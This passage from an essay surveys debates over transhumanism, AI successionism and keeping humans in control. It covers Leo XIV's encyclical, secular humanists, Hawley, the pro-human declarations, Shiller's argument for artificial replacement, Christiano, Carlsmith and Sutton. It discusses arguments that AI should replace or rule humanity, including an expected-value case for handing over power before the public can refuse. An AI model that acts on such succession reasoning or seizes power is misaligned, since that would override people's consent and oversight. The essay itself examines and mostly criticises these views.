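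Moravec is a useful test because he fits Geraci's pattern so well. He promised a form of immortality, but he also predicted the price of computing decades ahead, and his figures were about right. A reader who dismissed his book as prophecy would have missed one of the better technological forecasts of the century. But no measurement could have supported his belief that people would be glad to be succeeded by their mind children.

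In *Why Silicon Valley's Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You*, an opinion piece for TIME, Liz Bucar (2026) argues that technology leaders' eschatology, meaning their beliefs about how history ends, is shaping how companies develop AI in private. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* is just as critical of the industry but gives a more commercial account, in which companies like OpenAI first used AGI as shorthand for human-level machine intelligence and later made it central to their marketing. Executives can believe what they advertise, and sincere faith would lead to many of the same speeches as good marketing. Bucar's claim therefore needs evidence from decisions in which belief and profit favored different choices.

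Calling a belief religious is not in itself a criticism. Brennan notes that humanists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least 1933, when a group published the *Humanist Manifesto*. Brennan also says that if working together for a better world makes a community a religion, "I'm all for religion". The Catholic Church, which has its own account of how history ends, is one of transhumanism's critics.

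## The view that humans should stay human and in charge

In 2026 the Catholic Church set out its objections to transhumanism at length. This put it on the same side as secular philosophers, trade unions and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. All of them want humans to stay human and keep control of AI, but they disagree about why humans matter and how far people may change themselves.

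### Leo XIV's encyclical

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical, or letter setting out teaching for the whole Church, Pope Leo XIV (2026) addresses AI 135 years after Leo XIII wrote about industrial society. He compares transhumanism and posthumanism to an archipelago because they contain separate schools of thought that share assumptions. All of them give technology the central role and hope to get past the limits of the human condition. The more radical posthumanists also deny that humans hold a special place and imagine them blending with machines and the environment. Leo concedes that much of this is speculative, but he thinks it affects political and economic choices by changing what people imagine.

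His first argument is that people who see the human being as something to perfect or surpass will find it easier to accept that some lives are worth less, and to ask the most vulnerable for "necessary sacrifices". The history of eugenics supports this warning, and so does the prediction by the biologist at Dan Faggella's symposium that only a select group would survive the merge with AI. But the danger comes when people measure someone's worth by the trait they hope to improve. Doctors and teachers improve people every day without thinking less of the sick or the ignorant.

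Leo's second argument is that humanity flourishes "not despite limitations, but often through them". People learn compassion from illness and loss, and anyone who loves will sometimes suffer for it, so a life without suffering would be one without love. This is a good reason to want some limits, but not necessarily the present ones. Someone who never aged could still fail, quarrel and lose friends. Average life expectancy worldwide has more than doubled since 1900, and far fewer parents now lose a child, yet few people would say parents love their children less.

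Leo agrees that people should relieve suffering where they can, as does the International Theological Commission, a group of theologians who advise the Vatican. The commission's *Quo vadis, humanitas?*, published in March 2026 and quoted by Leo, warns against denying human frailty but also against resigning oneself to every limitation. It calls the transhumanist search for immortality naive and arrogant, and posthumanism a form of escapism. It also distinguishes between the two groups. Transhumanists still put humans at the centre, because they want people to have longer lives and greater abilities, while posthumanists, in the commission's strict sense, doubt that there is any human form worth preserving. Someone who hopes to upload his mind and someone who would happily leave the future to machines may therefore disagree completely about whether humanity matters.

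Leo and the commission both want people to become more than they are. Christians have long believed that God calls humans beyond their own nature, and Leo writes that the authentic "more than human" comes through God's grace. He and the transhumanists both hope to overcome death, but they disagree about who can do it. Readers who don't believe in grace will find this part of his answer much less consoling, because they would have to accept human limits without the promise that God will take them beyond those limits.

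Leo also states that AI systems feel neither joy nor pain and don't understand what they produce. If this remained true of every future machine, replacing humanity would leave nobody to enjoy the result. He gives little argument that it must remain true, but his case for human dignity doesn't depend on it. He believes dignity comes from God, not from being the only creature that can think.

His point about alignment doesn't depend on a religious premise. Earlier in the same chapter, he argues that making AI more moral is not enough if only a few people decide what counts as moral. Their outlook would become an "invisible infrastructure" in systems that everyone else has to use. He wants the public to be able to debate these values openly, and governments to be strong enough to slow development during that debate. This is a gap in alignment as researchers usually define it, since an AI system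 could do exactly what its makers intend and still impose their views on millions of people. But open debate can't replace the technical work, because it matters little who chooses the values if engineers don't know how to make a powerful system follow them.

Leo's proposal also has to account for the possibility that the public may choose badly. He believes in moral truths that hold whatever most people think, so he can't treat a vote as settling what is right. He can still reasonably prefer public debate, because citizens can see a mistake and argue against it, which is difficult when a company decides in private.

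### Value to whom?

Less than two weeks after the date of the encyclical, Sigal Samuel made a secular case for humanity in Vox. "Value isn't dispensed from some cosmic vantage point; it's always value to someone," she wrote, and humans are valuable to humans. Her argument is aimed at people like Faggella, who had urged his audience to ask "the cosmic questions". If Samuel is right, it makes no sense to say the universe would be better off with machines in charge, because the universe has no interests of its own. The change could only be better or worse for someone, such as the machines or the humans.

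If her argument is right, people have no duty to make way for something grander. But it doesn't show that a future of conscious machines would be worthless, because they would also be "someone", and their lives could be valuable to them. It also doesn't explain why humanity should be the group that counts. Members of a nation or a race can make the same claim about their own group, and people have done terrible things on that basis. The philosopher Bernard Williams, who defended favouring humans on similar grounds, had to answer the same objection.

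Leo and Samuel differ most deeply over where human worth comes from. The commission's theologians hold that dignity is a gift from God, neither constructed nor earned, so a person keeps it even if no one values them. Samuel's account offers no such guarantee, and her argument would be weaker if people came to despise humanity.

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, thinks that many people already do. In Vox's *How to fall in love with humanity again* (2026), she told Samuel that people have become lonelier, more tired and less able to trust each other as institutions and local networks of care have broken down. In her view, contempt for humanity, which some people mistake for enlightenment, is a symptom of this breakdown. This may help explain why transhumanism is gaining followers now, but not where the movement came from, because the Extropians were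 already making optimistic plans to leave their bodies in the early 1990s, long before social media.

Vallor also objects to calling AI "superhuman", arguing in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* that this way of talking erases what is most important about being human. Leo similarly writes that people who treat intelligence as the measure of everything lose sight of affection, commitment and relationships.

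Samuel and Vallor disagree with Leo about whether human nature is fixed. Samuel points out that people have always changed themselves, and that the diet farming brought even altered the shape of human jaws. She reads the encyclical as allowing technology to cure people but not to augment them, and thinks this is not enough to guide the future. Vallor calls the older idea of a fixed humanity "the naive version of humanism". Samuel's reading is slightly too strict, since Leo also welcomes technology that "unlocks new possibilities". But he insists that humanity must never be "replaced or surpassed", whereas Samuel wants people to discuss openly what their species should become. She fears that otherwise only successionists will have an answer.

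A humanism that allows for change has to say where change should stop. Otherwise, people could take one attractive step after another until, like Hans Moravec's uploads, their minds were no longer human. One possible limit comes from Vallor's book *The AI Mirror* (2024), which draws on the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset's idea that humans have no finished nature and must continually make themselves. If so, people might change almost anything about themselves except their ability to go on choosing. They could accept a better memory or a longer life, but not an arrangement in which AI systems make every important decision.

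### Hawley and the common man

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, brought the argument into American politics on 4 September 2025, in a speech to the National Conservatism Conference in Washington. He began with Gilgamesh, the king in an ancient Mesopotamian epic who finds a plant that restores youth and loses it to a snake. Hawley took the story to show that human dignity is tied to human frailty. He said that transhumanists despise ordinary limits and therefore ordinary people, especially those who do physical work for a living, and concluded that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist".

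Hawley's main evidence was Julian Huxley's 1957 essay, which describes the universe as becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings". Hawley took this to mean that only an elite would get to transcend humanity. But in the same essay Huxley wrote that the human species could transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity". Huxley did support eugenics, but the quotation doesn't support Hawley's reading.

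Hawley then made four demands:

1. Americans should have a right to meaningful work, and the law should reserve most jobs for humans, including driving and advice on critical medical treatment.
2. People should own the data they create and be able to sue companies that use it.
3. Companies should report when they replace workers with machines, government should inspect the most advanced AI systems, and strict standards should protect children from chatbots.
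4. Congress should not stop states from regulating AI.

None of these demands would restrict brain implants, genetic enhancement or attempts to defeat ageing. Most of them concern jobs and corporate power, and they would make as much sense if no one in Silicon Valley were a transhumanist. A haulage company, for example, can replace its drivers just to save money. Hawley partly acknowledged this when he said that AI was fulfilling transhumanist goals whatever its promoters believed. By June 2026 he had endorsed the Teamsters union's call for a law to keep self-driving trucks from replacing commercial drivers, according to Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026).

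Other conservatives at the 2025 conference attacked transhumanism. Rachel Bovard called it both boring and an existential threat "from the mephitic boardrooms of hell". A writer in The American Conservative replied that a threat from hell should not be boring.

### Statements and declarations

On 22 October 2025, seven weeks after Hawley's speech, the Future of Life Institute released a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. More than 700 people had signed at the launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), and the institute soon counted almost 65,000. The signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti, Prince Harry, Bannon, and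 Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that the proposal was not a ban in the usual sense, only a requirement for adequate safety measures. His description fits the first condition but not the second. Under the second, the public could refuse a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe, perhaps because people didn't want to live with something so much more capable than themselves. The second condition matters more to someone who wants humans to stay in charge.

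The institute also published a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone except the 5 per cent who supported the present unregulated development. That would include anyone who was unsure or wanted only light regulation, so 64 per cent is the better guide, although the institute that ran the poll campaigns for a ban.

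A longer list of demands followed in March 2026. The signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) warn of a "race to replace" people as workers, carers, companions and decision-makers, and add that an influential fringe wants to alter or replace humanity itself. They repeat the call for a ban on superintelligence and also want:

- an off-switch for powerful AI systems, and no systems that copy or improve themselves without human control;
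- safety tests for chatbots before release, and protection for children against emotional manipulation;
- no AI monopolies, and democratic consent to major changes in work and society;
- legal liability for developers, with criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm;
- no legal personhood for AI systems, and no systems designed in such a way that they would deserve it.

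The last demand is central to the dispute with successionists. Faggella wants a successor that is conscious, and many people would agree that a conscious machine had some claim to rights. The signatories can accept that and conclude that nobody should build one. This is more consistent than denying that a machine could ever matter morally. But a company with no reliable test for consciousness could break the rule without knowing it.

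The organisations behind the declaration range from the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA to the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories agree with the "spirit" of the principles, so they may not support every one. They are united on human control of AI but much less so on whether people should stay human in the distant future. Supporters include *The New Atlantis*, which is hostile to mind uploading, but also the London Futurists, who have long discussed human enhancement sympathetically, and Malo Bourgon, a colleague of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Despite the warning about altering humanity, no principle in the declaration forbids people to enhance themselves.

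In September 2026 the institute brought many of these people together in Washington for the Pro-Human Assembly. The National's *'Pro-human' or 'sick conspiracy'?* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called for a ban on AI systems too powerful for humans to control. Chip Roy, the Republican from the neighbouring district, said that God had given humans dominion over the planet and that technology should be their tool. Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* reported that the declaration had more than a million signatures, though the campaign's petition page, *Pro Human Declaration*, still listed a million as its goal in November.

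A campaign called Team Human followed on 3 October, supported by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. Its video creators asked their audiences to support a global slowdown of AI through international agreements. Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) reports that the organisers want governments to monitor specialised chips and set up an international body modelled on the nuclear inspectorate. The creators claim over 300 million subscribers between them, but many people subscribe to several channels, and viewers don't necessarily support the campaign.

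In the week of the assembly, President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". Neil Chilson, a former Federal Trade Commission official, made a more substantial criticism. He compared the current calls for regulation to those of AT&T, which welcomed regulation in 1913 and then had a monopoly for about seventy years. This is a fair warning about AI companies that ask for rules. It applies less well to teachers and clergy, who have no AI business to protect, though the unions do have jobs to defend.

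Politicians can also use pro-human language without changing anything, so listeners can learn more from which systems a speaker would forbid than from his claim to be on humanity's side. Tech Policy Press' *Confronting Empty Humanism in AI Policy* notes that Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson used the phrase "human flourishing" 17 times in one conversation. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance argued for deregulation while assuring his audience that AI would not replace human workers.

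### Have humans not always changed themselves?

Transhumanists often reply that it is too late to keep humans as they are. Farming changed human jaws and genes, and many adults can digest milk only because their ancestors kept cattle. Writing let people store memories outside their heads. The line between healing and enhancement is also unclear, because a vaccine gives a healthy child an immunity the child was not born with. If these changes were acceptable, they argue, objecting to the next one seems arbitrary.

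Leo accepts that technology has been part of the human story from the beginning, and he judges it by the vision that guides it. Following John Paul II, he asks whether a technology makes life on earth "more human". By this test, he could welcome an implant that lets a paralysed man speak to his wife but reject the same implant if people used it to rank workers by mental speed.

This answer is more useful to people judging their own choices than to regulators, who can inspect a device but not the vision behind it. It may also permit more than Leo intends. He says people can embrace progress so long as they keep their capacity for relationship and love, which he calls the essence of humanity. A woman who lived for 300 years with a much better memory might keep that capacity, and might even love more wisely after so much experience. Leo would have to explain why she had surpassed humanity in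 a way he forbids.

Samuel fully concedes the objection, which is why she wants a new humanism. Once she does, the long history of change becomes a much weaker argument against her. People who have often chosen to change can still refuse a change imposed on them. They could adopt writing, vaccines and spectacles without giving up the power to decide what came next, and they later abandoned many other inventions. If AI systems took over that power, people might have no way to get it back.

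The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who wants to keep the human body or mind exactly as it is, but it has little force against people who mainly want humans to stay in charge. Hawley and most of the declaration's signatories are in the second group, whatever they think of transhumanism, because their demands limit what companies may do with AI and leave people free to change themselves.

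## Would the loss of humanity matter if AI flourished?

People who want humans to stay in charge mostly take it for granted that the end of humanity would be a terrible loss. The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that it could be the kindest thing people ever did for the future. Richard Sutton and Dan Faggella have reached far more people with similar conclusions, but Shiller sets out each premise, so readers can see what they would have to believe to accept his conclusion.

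### Shiller's argument

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that match natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness and the capacity for love and joy.
2. It will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
3. When people can make future generations much better off at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who those generations will be.
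4. Land, energy and materials are limited, and they would support better lives if they went to artificial creatures instead of humans.
5. Once such creatures are possible, humanity should therefore arrange its own extinction.

He has in mind a gentle extinction in which nobody would die early. Each generation would be smaller than the last, or would raise artificial children instead of natural ones. He calls this "the good and decent thing" to do and leaves open whether refusing would be wrong.

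Premise 2 is less plausible now than when Shiller wrote. He pictured designers choosing every trait of a new mind, even whether it had a gambling problem. Engineers today train AI systems instead of choosing their traits, so Shiller in effect assumes that somebody has solved alignment. Somebody may do so one day, but until then his argument does not support handing the world to systems like today's.

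Shiller argues for premise 3 from a case that most people accept. Suppose a government burns cheap coal for a century. The policy affects who meets whom and therefore who is born, so the people living with the heat in 2150 would never have existed without it. If their lives are worth living, they can hardly say that the policy harmed them, yet it still seems wrong. Shiller infers that people have duties about how well off future generations are, whoever they turn out to be. He sees no good reason why such a duty should forbid making the future worse but never call for making it better.

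Someone could accept the coal example and still reject premise 3 by holding that people owe whoever comes next a decent life, with enough to eat, a tolerable climate and freedom from terrible disease. Burning the coal breaks that duty, but having ordinary human children doesn't, even if a machine could have been happier.

Premise 3 also has odd implications when applied only to humans. If the people of a peaceful nation inherited a much gloomier temperament than their neighbours, and no medicine could change it, Shiller's reasoning implies that they should stop having children and leave their land to their happier neighbours. He might accept this, since he borrows the bioethicist Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should choose the possible child likely to have the best life. Most people would be appalled, and would conclude that a community's claim to a future does not depend on having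 the happiest members.

Premise 4 is supposed to explain why humans should disappear instead of sharing the world with AI. But Shiller allows that people could keep a "token number" of humans in small communities for diversity. If some can stay, the dispute is only about how many. He also considers only the Earth's resources, which are a tiny part of what spacefaring machines could use.

In a footnote, Shiller says it is about equally plausible that people should end all animal life on Earth, because wild animals suffer so much. He recognises that these conclusions sound strange, and writes that sceptics can instead treat his argument as a proof that at least one of its assumptions is false.

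### What the last generations would lose

Premise 3 applies only if the loss to people alive now is comparatively small. Shiller thinks it could be, because the last humans would have each other and their artificial progeny for company. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gave a reason to doubt this in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), where "afterlife" means the lives of other people after one's own death.

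Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He then considers a nonviolent version, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans become infertile but everyone already alive lives a full life. In both cases, he thinks, people would lose interest in much of what they do. A scientist would see little point in starting work on a cancer treatment that would take fifty years to develop. Reformers and builders would have no future generations to work for, and even music and books might come to seem hollow. Because people carry on with these activities knowing that they themselves will die, Scheffler concludes that in this respect the survival of strangers matters more to them than their own.

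His imagined worlds have no heirs, whereas Shiller's has artificial ones. John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that such beings could make people's lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after ours. Such offspring would help a mathematician who leaves a proof half finished, but not the cancer researcher. They would help someone who has spent a lifetime keeping a small language alive only if the machines spoke it.

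Danaher's suggestion also fits poorly with Shiller's hopes. Shiller wants creatures far more varied than humans and free of human constraints, but the less these heirs resemble people, the fewer human projects they are likely to carry on. Scheffler's claim is a conjecture about how people would react, and some would surely adapt. But it still means Shiller needs to argue that the last generations would find their lives worthwhile, and company alone may not be enough to make them feel that way.

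### Is it speciesist to prefer humans?

Shiller thinks people resist his conclusion partly out of bias, and he compares attachment to one's species with prejudice in favour of one's own race or sex. The comparison holds for suffering. If a machine can feel pain, ignoring its pain because it is made of silicon is the same kind of mistake as ignoring a person's pain because of their skin colour. Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* (2024), points out that even people as worried about AI as Eliezer Yudkowsky generally accept this.

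The comparison applies less clearly to the wish for humanity to continue. Bernard Williams defended a special concern for humans in *The Human Prejudice*, published in 2006, three years after his death. He thought it hardly surprising that humans are more important to each other. He wrote that critics of speciesism often suppose that anyone who puts humans first must think humans matter more in the scheme of things, but he denied, as Sigal Samuel later did, that there is any such scheme.

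Williams also argued that this preference works differently from racism. When racists had to justify themselves, they rarely cited skin colour alone, but claimed falsely that black people were less intelligent or less moral. By contrast, "It's a human being" seems to need no further justification. Rescuers who hear that people are trapped in a burning building don't ask how clever they are. Williams described the underlying idea as loyalty to one's species.

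Williams's critics have a good answer. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of teaching notes, argues that people don't need a cosmic viewpoint to object to speciesism. They can judge from an ordinary human viewpoint that a loyalty goes too far, and must then ask which group loyalties are acceptable. Grau, in *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016), defends Williams against several of Savulescu's complaints, including that species membership is arbitrary. But family membership is arbitrary too, and few people object to family loyalty itself, only to some of the things people do in its name. For example, a father may carry his own child out of a fire first, but he may not steal another child's kidney for her.

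Williams's case is also weaker for AI than for animals. He reasoned that because no other creature on Earth can argue back, the only question about animals is how humans should treat them. A white man who took that attitude to people of other races would already be prejudiced. Williams expected the situation to change if intelligent aliens arrived, and AI systems can already argue. If some of them are conscious, loyalty to humanity will look more like loyalty to a nation and will need similar limits.

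Williams ended with a thought experiment about aliens who are kind, reasonable and much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They offer to rid people, painlessly, of their prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities. He then supposed that the aliens decide, after careful study, that humans are beyond reform and that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. Anyone who has rejected every merely human attachment might have to agree. Williams thought the only question left would be "Which side are you on?" A determined successionist could choose the aliens' side, and Williams does not prove that this would be a mistake. But he shows how much the successionist is asking people to give up, and that calling their refusal a prejudice is not enough to show that they are wrong.

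Another difference is that racism has victims, but if people never build a conscious successor, nobody exists who could complain about the decision. The charge of speciesism will therefore have much more force once conscious machines exist than it has as a reason to create them.

### Achievements that nobody enjoys

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagined a society economically and technologically more advanced than any today, in which no one is conscious. He called it "a Disneyland without children". If AI successors were not conscious, replacing humanity with them would be a disaster even by Shiller's standards, because he wants replacement for the sake of the successors' well-being.

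Shiller answers the doubt in a footnote. Artificial devices can do more and more of what neurons do. If the activity of neurons explains everything people do, then a machine with the right artificial neurons would behave as people do, and there would be considerable pressure to think that it had similar experiences. This argument is reasonable for a close copy of a brain, but it is much weaker for today's AI systems, which borrow only loosely from biology. Scott Alexander notes in *Should The Future Be Human?* that human consciousness seems closely tied to brain waves, and that current AI has nothing like them. Brain waves could be an accident of how nerve cells work, so their absence proves little. Alexander hopes that anything clever enough to outcompete humans will be at least as conscious as they are, but he admits that consciousness may come with only a few kinds of information processing.

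Meeting such machines may not reveal whether they have inner lives. In the essay "Gentleness and the artificial Other", Carlsmith recalls Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers living among grizzly bears in Alaska. Treadwell petted and filmed the bears and said he would die for them, and in 2003 one of them killed and ate him and his girlfriend. Werner Herzog, who made a documentary about him, saw only indifference in the bears' faces. Carlsmith agrees that Treadwell saw more friendship than was there, but adds that bears are probably conscious and deserve care. By the same reasoning, a machine's charm or hostility would not show whether it feels anything. A machine will also be harder to judge than a bear, because its makers will have trained it to seem human.

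*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2024) argues that if people create AI systems that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to protect humanity from them without mistreating them. So experiments that might reveal whether machines are conscious could wrong the machines.

### A worked example

Suppose that humanity's future is worth 1. A successor's future is worth 10 if the successor is conscious, which has a probability of 0.2, and nothing if it isn't. There are then three options:

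- **Keep humanity whatever happens:** 1.
- **Replace humanity now:** 0.2 × 10 = 2.
- **Wait until the question is settled, then hand over only to a conscious successor:** 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8, less the cost of the delay.

Replacing humanity now is better than keeping it forever, but waiting is better than either unless the delay loses more than 0.8 in value, which is the value of humanity's future in the cases where the machines turn out to feel nothing. People who wait can still hand over later, but they can't undo a handover to an unconscious successor. So even someone who thinks a conscious successor would be worth ten times as much as humanity has a reason to wait.

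The reason fails in at least four situations.

**Waiting is dangerous.** If war or some other disaster has a chance *d* of destroying everything in the meantime, waiting is worth 2.8 × (1 − *d*), which falls below 2 once *d* exceeds about 29 per cent. If a conscious successor is worth 1,000 instead of 10, the threshold drops to 0.4 per cent, so people with the highest hopes for AI have the most reason to hurry if they think civilisation is fragile. Lost time matters far less than the risk of disaster, for the reason Bostrom gave in "Astronomical Waste".

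Nobody can settle the question. Waiting for researchers to develop a test that is equally reliable for conscious and unconscious machines would be worthwhile only if the test were right more than about 69 per cent of the time. If it were right 90 per cent of the time, waiting would have a value of 2.54.

If the successor has a 0.99 probability of being conscious, waiting adds only 0.01 to a total of about 9.9, so a risk of disaster of just over one in a thousand would cancel the gain.

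**Humans would refuse to step aside.** If the chance that humans would hand over to a successor they knew to be conscious is below about 56 per cent, replacing them now has a higher expected value than waiting. This gives a convinced successionist a motive to act before the public can refuse, which is a good reason for other people to worry.

The example also favors replacement by assuming that an unconscious successor is the worst outcome. Suppose instead that a conscious successor is as likely to be miserable, with a future worth −10, as happy. Replacing humanity now is then worth 0 on average, while waiting until people can tell the difference is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9.

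The example also assumes that humans and machines cannot both have a future. If both could flourish, humanity's 1 would be safe and the machines would add an expected 2. The total of 3 is better than any other option, and nobody would have to wait for it. Émile P. Torres would reply that humans could not survive beside such machines for long.

### Which successors would be good ones?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave a similar reason for patience in a 2018 post called "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?" Even if people knew how to build an unaligned AI that would probably be a good successor, he would prefer an aligned one, because it would leave people time to think before they did anything irreversible. He treats a good unaligned successor as a fallback if alignment proves too hard.

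Christiano sets a high standard for such a successor. He would have to prefer giving it control of the world to a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. He also distinguishes whether an AI can suffer from whether its goals are good. A conscious machine deserves decent treatment, but what happens to the galaxy depends mainly on the machine's goals, which could be worthless. So the 10 in the worked example should go only to conscious successors that also have good goals.

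Many people expect AI systems to have good goals because they think of them as children. Christiano thinks it would be just as accurate to compare them to the corporations people create, and imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues against this kind of pessimism on the grounds that many people get their low opinion of unaligned AI from a stereotype, the paperclip maximizer. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that unaligned AIs would have good goals.

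Christiano thinks some unaligned successors would be good, and he defends this with a deliberately outlandish example. People could simulate an evolving world on a computer until it produced a civilisation, check whether its members would treat others kindly in the same position, and hand the world over to them only if they would. If every kind civilisation did this, they would in effect swap homes and avoid a 10 per cent risk of extinction. He is applying the golden rule, since humans would want the same treatment if they were inside the computer. In 2018 he guessed that a good successor could recover about a quarter of the value lost by failing at alignment, though he said more thought might move the figure to zero or above 90 per cent.

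Alexander wants successors to be conscious, to be separate individuals rather than one hive mind, and to care about art, science and philosophy. An AI with almost any goal would develop some of these traits, since even a paperclip maximizer would study physics to make better machines. It might not care about music, because music seems to be a by-product of how human brains happen to work. He concludes that making a successor to be proud of would take the same work as making one that people could trust to decide humanity's fate.

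Robin Hanson's objection about descendants applies to all such requirements, and he adds that people today are glad the ancient Greeks didn't make them more Greek. Carlsmith replies that almost everyone is glad of whatever process gave them their values. If people accidentally created a civilisation devoted to maximising suffering, its members would be glad that nobody had interfered. He suggests asking instead whether the Greeks, on reflection, would be glad of how values changed. Aristotle defended slavery, but if someone had explained why it is wrong, he might have changed his mind and been pleased that later generations abolished it.

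This is a strong reply, but Carlsmith remains uneasy. Anyone who distrusts a machine because its values differ slightly from their own could distrust most other people for the same reason, and end up wanting control over everything. In *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith therefore looks to how people with different values already live together, such as through tolerance and respect for each other's boundaries. He doesn't think these guarantee a good future, but they do limit what anyone may do to bring about the future they prefer.

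### Who may choose for everyone?

Alexander imagines that scientists detect an alien fleet on its way to kill all humans and take the Earth. The aliens are conscious and more advanced than humans, and they have hopes and dreams. He thinks even Larry Page would want people to stop the fleet if they found a way. He argues that stopping it would not be speciesist, any more than it was racist for Native Americans to resist the colonists. The aliens would be violating people's rights to life, liberty and property, and being superior would not excuse them.

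Shiller also says his argument does not justify replacing people against their wishes, and that a right to reproductive autonomy may leave everyone free to have natural children. Humanity would then end only if practically everyone chose not to have any, since a few thousand families could keep the species going indefinitely. A company that released a superintelligence nobody could stop would deny those families that choice, so Shiller's argument would not justify the release.

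Successionists can object that inventors have always changed the world without asking, and that nobody voted on the printing press. Refusing to build a successor is also a choice made for everyone, including people who would welcome one and patients who hope AI will cure them. These are fair points, but people could still regulate the printing press or stop using it, and a generation that declines to build a successor leaves the next one free to decide otherwise. A surgeon may operate without permission on an unconscious patient because the patient can't answer, but humanity can answer. Majority votes and unanimous consent are both seriously flawed ways to ask, but that doesn't give a few engineers or investors the authority to decide by themselves.

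The argument from consent doesn't show that a world without humans would be worse. If people freely had fewer children over many centuries until no humans were left, nobody's rights would have been violated, and anyone who still thought it a tragedy would have to appeal to something like Williams's loyalty. But the choice would have to be free, and Christiano warned that companies will be able to build AI systems that are very good at winning sympathy, whether or not the systems deserve it. People who agreed to step aside because such systems had won their sympathy would have consented only in a very weak sense.

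## Is replacement by AI inevitable?

Asking humanity for its consent makes sense only if humanity is able to refuse. Richard Sutton told Patel in 2025 that succession was inevitable, and gave four reasons:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity, and people don't agree about how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, and will go on to build superintelligence.
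4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

The first step is true today, and Sutton needs it because a united humanity could decide not to build superintelligence. But stopping a technology requires much less agreement than a shared view of how the world should be run. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed about very little in the 1960s and 1970s, yet they worked together to eradicate smallpox. Only a few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, can now train the most advanced AI, so few governments would have to agree. Reaching agreement will become harder if computing gets cheap enough for many more groups to train such AI.

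The second step is likely if research continues, but succession doesn't depend on it. Engineers already build AI systems whose workings they can't explain, and they might build a superintelligence the same way.

There is no obvious technical reason to doubt the third step. Chess programs didn't stop improving when they reached the level of the best humans. But the claim that researchers won't stop is a prediction about what people will choose, so it depends heavily on whether anyone can make them stop.

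The fourth step of Sutton's argument is the weakest. Intelligence surely helped humans dominate chimpanzees, but the most intelligent people seldom rule human societies. The physicists who built the atomic bomb, for example, had little say in its use. Power also comes from law, property, weapons and the loyalty of others, and an AI system has none of these unless people grant them or it seizes them. Sutton could answer that the gap in intelligence between a superintelligence and people would be far larger than the gap between physicists and presidents, and that companies are already giving AI systems money to spend and computers to run. The fourth step is therefore plausible for systems that have their own goals and the freedom to pursue them, but much less plausible for something like Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI, which would have no goals of its own.

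Sutton said that all four steps seemed sure to happen. If each has a 90 per cent chance, given the earlier ones, the chance of all four happening is only about 66 per cent.

The argument's conclusion is also much weaker than replacement. If the second and third steps are right, AI will surpass people, and if the fourth is right too, AI will rule, though Sutton counts "augmented humans" among the possible rulers. None of this implies that humans will die out. Japan's emperors lost most of their power to military rulers in the late twelfth century, but their family is still on the throne. The emperors were useful to the military rulers because they made the government look legitimate, but a superintelligence might have no such use for people. That is a further premise, close to the one Émile P. Torres relies on, and Sutton doesn't argue for it.

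### The case that technology follows its own course

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, defend technological determinism at more length in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, and say that people can obstruct the stream but it will eventually reach the valley floor. Their argument relies mostly on history and economics, whereas the founders of e/acc appealed to physics for a similar conclusion.

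Barnett and colleagues' historical evidence is that different people keep inventing the same things. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both ran jet engines in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. When the Aztecs and the Spanish met in 1519, their ancestors had been apart for more than 10,000 years, but both civilisations had irrigation, street grids, currency and tax officials. Barnett and colleagues conclude that each invention depends on earlier ones, and that once those exist somebody will soon take the next step. Kelly (2010), a founding editor of *Wired*, had used similar evidence to suggest that if history ran again, much the same inventions would appear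 in much the same order.

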